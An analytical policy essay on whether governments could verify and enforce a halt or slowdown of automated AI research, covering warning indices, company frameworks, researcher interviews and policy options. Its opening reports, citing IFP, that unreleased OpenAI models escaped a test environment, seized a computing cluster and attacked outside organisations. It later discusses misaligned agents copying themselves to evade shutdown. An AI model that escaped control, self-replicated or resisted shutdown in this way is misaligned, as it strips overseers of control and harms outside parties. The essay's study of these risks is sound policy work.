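So far, most evidence that anyone can stop automated work comes from companies stopping their own. One example is OpenAI's temporary shutdown of a training service in July 2026. IFP reports that in the same month, copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to shut down the service on its own machines and could end the shutdown at any time.

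This shows that a frontier company can interrupt its AI work when it wants to, even when agents do much of that work. An outside authority would find it harder to enforce a halt. OpenAI knew where its computers were, had the authority to switch them off and did not have to prove to anyone that they stayed off. Inspectors would have to find the machines, possibly against the owner's wishes, and then convince a rival state that no others were running. OpenAI's shutdown also left its competitors free to continue their research.

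The takeover of OpenAI's cluster shows that even an owner's control of compute can be incomplete. IFP adds that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents. Misaligned AI agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, might resist a halt by copying themselves to other computers or evading shutdown.

Outsiders have had some success restricting deployment, which is narrower than a halt. IFP mentions that the US government restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of its cyberattack abilities. Regulators need little access to check such a restriction, since they can see whether customers are using the model. That would not show them whether Anthropic's own agents were still using it for research.

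IFP proposes a contest that would come closer to testing an outsider's control. Teams from government institutes and AI companies would each run real AI work on a small cluster and make mock agreements about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another had cheated. To match a halt on automated research, the agreements would have to permit ordinary use of a model but forbid its use for AI research. Each cluster would draw less than a megawatt, enough for roughly 770 H100s, and the other teams would know that it existed. The contest could therefore show whether inspectors can detect banned research on declared chips, but not whether they can find hidden chips.

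## Deciding when to act if the marker cannot be seen in advance

Suppose a government adopts parity as its marker, meaning that AI alone could do research as fast as people alone once did. It has to start preparing before parity, because the inspections and chip registers that would replace control through researchers take time to build. It therefore needs a warning well before parity, and Barnett doubts that anyone has one.

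### Why the marker may be visible only in hindsight

According to Barnett, nobody knows how far AI chips can spread before governments lose track of them, what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, or how to measure whether a model could carry AI development to a dangerous level by itself. Governments may therefore learn where a threshold was only after crossing it.

With automated research, some of this delay is unavoidable. Evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and by then its developer can't prove it has deleted every copy. Directly testing what agents can do without people would take months more. Evaluators could try to predict the next model's abilities from earlier models, but an error of one generation is enough to miss the marker.

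Barnett advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals. He reasons that a government that tracks chips unnecessarily wastes some money, whereas one that waits too long can't regain control of a model that has already spread. This argument is convincing for measures with small downsides but weaker for those with large ones, because lifting an unnecessary halt would not recover the lost years of research.

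### How much warning an index gives

If a verification system takes two years to build, governments have to start at least two years before the marker, and earlier if they first have to negotiate an agreement. Some steps could go faster. For example, the MIRI draft gives states 120 days to gather their larger chip clusters, but it assumes that inspectors already have working tools.

Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If officials had chosen 90% on this index as their marker, triggers at lower values would give them the months of warning shown in the next table. One column assumes that the index keeps gaining 25 points every six months. The other assumes an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of work that Claude leads to work that it doesn't lead keeps growing about 35-fold every six months.

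| Value at which officials start building | Warning if the index rises in a straight line | Warning if it follows an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 months | 11 months |
| 10% | 19 months | 7 months |
| 26% | 15 months | 5 months |

None of these triggers gives two years' warning. Even officials who had started when Claude led 1% of the work would have finished too late. Anthropic published the August figure in September, so outsiders would have lost another few weeks.

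The marker could be much further away than the two columns suggest, and neither is a forecast. Claude may have taken over the easiest work first, leaving tasks on which progress will be slower. Even if Claude led all the work, research might still depend on the people who request and approve it.

The marker could also be closer. If research depends on people for only a few tasks, it might reach the marker through one new model that can do those tasks, even if the index barely moves.

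Forecasts don't give a firm date either. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A two-year project would have to begin in 2026 if the leaders are right, but could wait until 2030 if METR's model is.

### What companies promise to do at their thresholds

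Companies have set their own triggers, and Anthropic has already met one. The company once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So when it met its threshold for dramatic acceleration in November, its policy did not require it to stop.

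Anthropic did slow down a little that month, though it presented this as voluntary. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a model before using its results to improve later ones. Since mid-October, Anthropic has given six METR researchers access similar to its employees'.

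OpenAI promised more in its framework of April 2025. The company must strengthen its security if a model reaches the lower of two levels for self-improvement, and if a model reaches the higher level, fully automated research, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI might recognise the higher level only once AI progress was five times as fast as in 2024. If it took three months to confirm that speed, OpenAI would by then have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

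Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies mainly on protecting weights and on safety reviews before wide deployment, including internal deployment. All three companies wrote their own rules and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did. OpenAI is still working towards an automated AI researcher, although Kahn quotes it as admitting that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

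### What AI researchers think of red lines

A government could set a trigger that companies cannot rewrite. Researchers often call such a trigger a red line, a limit that should bring a major response from developers or governments if anyone crosses it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 and asked whether such a trigger would work. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

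Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other dangers, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Participants were divided over red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance without surveillance that would be hard to justify. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. For example, a red line based on the index, such as "Claude leads 90% of the work", would be easy to check but may have little to do with whether research could continue without people, which is the danger itself and very hard to check. Another participant said that early red lines could block useful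 work, but "setting them too late means they're useless when you actually need them."

Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research companies have automated and more visibility into the models they use only internally. Reports would help a government that doesn't know where to set a limit, though they would not stop anyone from exceeding it. They would matter most if companies kept their best research models to themselves. According to Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to do this increasingly. In a separate count of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release.

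The share of all AI researchers who have this worry may be lower than the 20 out of 25 interviewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on the subject or attended workshops about it, and those who accepted may have been more concerned than those who declined. One author did the main coding of the transcripts alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR dates from October 2025, so some participants may have changed their minds.

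### What acting early costs

A halt or slowdown that comes too early delays whatever good AI would have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of unnecessary delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented.

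Time gained early may also be less useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He says that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against slowing down early, but it doesn't apply to tracking chips or building inspection tools, which would have been just as useful if governments had begun in 2023.

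The choice also depends on how much governments would lose if they could no longer halt AI. Let p be the chance that the marker passes in the coming year and governments later need a halt, and let V be the value of still being able to carry one out. Acting this year is worth its cost C if p × V exceeds C. If p is 0.5%, preparation that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile if V is above $200 billion. A halt that costs $500 billion a year is worthwhile only if V is above $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

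These figures are illustrative, and the comparison is crude, since preparation might not be ready in time and a halt would also prevent other harms. Still, the figures help explain why people who agree about the evidence can disagree about what to do. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By these figures, a danger of that size would justify the preparation but not the halt. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone would set V far higher and might support a halt at even smaller odds.

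### Comparing the responses

The responses differ most in what happens if a government is wrong about when the marker will arrive.

| Response | If the marker is less than two years away | If it is many years away |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Acts while restricting researchers still works | Gives up years of benefits |
| Ban on fully automated research only | Helps if inspectors can tell it from assisted research | Costs little for now |
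| Preparation | May not be ready in time | Ready early, at low cost |
| Negotiated slower pace | Gains time to finish preparing | Delays benefits |
| Waiting for clearer evidence | May lose the chance to halt | Avoids needless costs |

The case for an immediate halt is that halting would never be easier than it is now, since AI cannot yet continue the research without people. The Center for AI Safety reports that over 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Such a ban would be narrower than a halt to all frontier development, but enforcing it would require stopping development before anyone reached that level.

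Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns whether a halt could work, and it would be much weaker if those states joined an agreement to halt. The lack of mature verification tools is a more serious obstacle to a halt.

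Banning only fully automated research would still let people use AI, including to help with research. Representative Ro Khanna called for such a ban in September, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had already proposed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. Without clear criteria, a company could comply by having one employee approve everything.

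Amodei's proposed law includes a milder version, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. How much this would slow the loop depends on how long a generation takes. If a new model normally needs 90 days to help produce the next one, this wait would make the cycle 67% to 100% longer, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait would make it 16% longer. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

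Preparation is the option most likely to be worthwhile whether the marker is near or far. Barnett proposes that governments require new chips to report their location in order to work, and encourage small users to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. He also proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their main data centres are. The START treaties set a precedent for this kind of openness by letting the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

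IFP supports many of the same measures for a different purpose. Barnett wants to keep a halt possible, while IFP wants governments to set thresholds in advance and, if companies exceed them, to encourage those companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or new uses of AI. Progress could still be much faster than today. IFP thinks a government without a plan might react to a crisis with something worse, such as a broad ban on data centres. Its 23 proposals include at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything it does, and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Those controls could make China less willing to accept joint inspections.

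In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone.

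Amodei's September call for a slowdown went further. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then sets common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The best reason to slow down is that it could leave more time to prepare. If the marker were 12 months away at the current pace, halving that pace would move it to 24 months, just long enough to build a verification system that takes two years. The companies might agree to a slowdown more readily than to a halt, since they would keep selling and improving their models.

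Amodei's condition is that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and he would keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. President Trump objected that "whoever wins AI wins". His argument is serious if no agreement with China is possible, because a country that slowed alone could lose its lead and its influence over the rules. It is much weaker against a slowdown that both countries could verify, which is another reason to develop the verification tools first.

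The case for waiting is that the evidence for a dangerous acceleration is still weak. Salvaggio argues that copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, so more copies may not supply the variety that sustained self-improvement needs. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected automation to arrive gradually and visibly, which would give governments time to respond. But change that researchers consider gradual can still be too fast for governments. Amodei wrote in June that legislation moves very slowly compared with AI, and he now expects that companies will have to act before the law does. Waiting would also produce clearer evidence only if someone collected it, and IFP finds policymakers poorly equipped to do so.
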